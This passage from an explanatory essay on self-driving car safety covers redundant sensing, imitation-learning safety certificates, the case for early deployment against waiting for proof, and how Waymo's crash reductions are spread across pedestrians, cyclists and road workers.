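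Like the other written principles, the formula relies on what a trained network detects. The Mobileye researchers propose using separate sensing systems, so that a mistake by one is unlikely to coincide with a mistake by another. In a hypothetical case where two systems each miss a vehicle once in 10,000 hours and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of each system's misses happen because low sun blinds both, they will fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Systems trained on similar recordings may well share blind spots, and a company can find out how many only by driving.

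The model does not cover some harms. A Waymo could keep a safe distance from every vehicle while driving down a lane closed for roadworks. Changing its own following distance would not have helped in the 48 crashes where someone hit a Waymo from behind.

### Certificates for learned policies

RSS adds a safety check around the learned driver without changing the driver itself. Control engineers have also tried to prove how a policy trained by imitation will behave. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that an imitator can end up in situations unlike those in its training data for two reasons. It may copy the expert imperfectly, so that small errors accumulate, or it may be pushed off course despite copying perfectly, because of a gust of wind or a slight error in the engineers' model of the vehicle.

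Their design handles the two problems in separate layers. The upper layer is a network trained to match the expert's actions and also how those actions would change if the situation were slightly different. For a car, that would mean learning how much further a driver turns the wheel for each extra ten centimetres of drift. The lower layer is an ordinary controller, with no training, that constantly compares the vehicle's actual motion with what the model predicted and corrects for the difference. If $W$ measures the distance between two spreads of possible outcomes, then

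$$W(\text{expert},\text{actual})\;\le\;W(\text{expert},\text{learned})+W(\text{learned},\text{actual})$$

Here "learned" means what the network would do if the vehicle model were exactly right. The upper layer limits the first term on the right and the lower layer limits the second, so together they limit how far the vehicle can stray from what the expert would have done. Engineers can calculate the lower layer's limit in advance without collecting any data.

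This is progress on a weakness of imitation learning, since the better-known remedies need an expert on call or a realistic simulator. But the result applies to systems whose basic physics engineers already know and whose starting state lies within known bounds. It concerns a vehicle's motion, described by a state such as its position and speed. Gahlawat and colleagues hope to extend the approach to systems that rely on cameras, but this kind of certificate doesn't yet cover cases where a network fails to detect a cone.

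The guarantee also covers only how closely the car matches the expert drivers it learned from. A car guaranteed to match the Austin drivers exactly would yield less often to people with dark skin, as those drivers did.

### The cost of waiting

Many people in the industry reply that guarantees are the wrong thing to ask for, because human drivers kill people every day while engineers look for proofs. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

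About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. If cars that were 10% safer than people did a fifth of the driving, they would prevent about 730 deaths a year, so waiting five years for something better would mean about 3,700 more deaths. It is therefore hard to defend keeping such cars off the road until someone can prove that they will never cause a crash, which nobody asks of a new human driver.

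It is hard to tell whether the cars are 10% safer or 10% more dangerous, and if they were more dangerous, releasing them early would cause about 730 more deaths a year. A fleet would need to drive about 25 billion miles, roughly 90 times as far as Waymo has, to have even a 50% chance of showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 95% confidence. The argument for early release is most striking for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, but fatality data can't establish that those cars are safer at all.

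Waymo doesn't have this problem on city streets, because an 82% reduction in injury crashes is too large to be luck or a quirk of the method. Keeping those cars off the streets until someone had proved them safe would very probably have led to hundreds more injuries. The same reasoning doesn't support Waymo's freeway service, which has no comparable record, and the known incidents there put road workers at risk. California's decision to close the freeways to Waymo and leave the streets open fits the evidence quite well. The closure does harm if the cars are in fact safer than human drivers on freeways too, but testing with a specialist at the wheel is a way to find out without exposing road workers to a car that nobody can stop in time.

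The argument from delay, if convincing, also applies to simpler technology. Potter reports that NHTSA has just postponed a requirement for automatic emergency braking on new cars by two years. The agency expected the requirement to prevent 362 deaths.

### Who bears the remaining harm

Lower totals can also hide a change in who gets hurt, as has happened with human drivers. In 2025 American road deaths fell by 6.7%, but Potter notes that deaths of cyclists rose by 4%, to 1,148.

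Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 10 of them from a small minority. Driverless cars replace them and injure 18 people, 12 of them from the minority. Total injuries have fallen by 82%, as in Waymo's data, but members of the minority are 20% more likely to be injured than before. Someone who cares only about the total would welcome the change, but most people would probably not accept the lower total as an excuse and would want the company to find out why the cars injure so many members of one group.

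Waymo's figures are somewhat reassuring on this point. Injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists alike, so the cars have not protected their passengers by shifting danger onto people outside. The small number of pedestrian injuries also limits how badly any large group can have fared. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. Even if all 7 had injured people from the same group, that group would be better off as long as human drivers would have injured more than 7 of its members. This is true of a group that makes up a tenth of injured pedestrians, or about 9 of the 93, provided the estimate for human drivers is about right.

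The figures cannot establish how safe the cars are for smaller groups. People with visible signs of homelessness accounted for about 2% of the encounters in Austin. If human drivers would have injured two such people over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo's cars injured four, the total would look just as good. The published data do not record which groups the injured pedestrians belonged to, and there are too few injuries for a breakdown to mean much. Paired scenes in a simulator would be more informative.

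Road workers are another small group. Passengers get a faster ride from a freeway service, while workers behind the cones face a danger that most human drivers would not have imposed on them. Transport unions and road workers' associations have raised this, according to Infobae. Waymo's injury figures don't reflect this danger, because none of the cars that drove into closed lanes hit anyone. A regulator that waited for those figures to change would not act until a worker was hurt, so it makes sense to count each entry into a closed lane as a failure even if no one is hurt, as California did.
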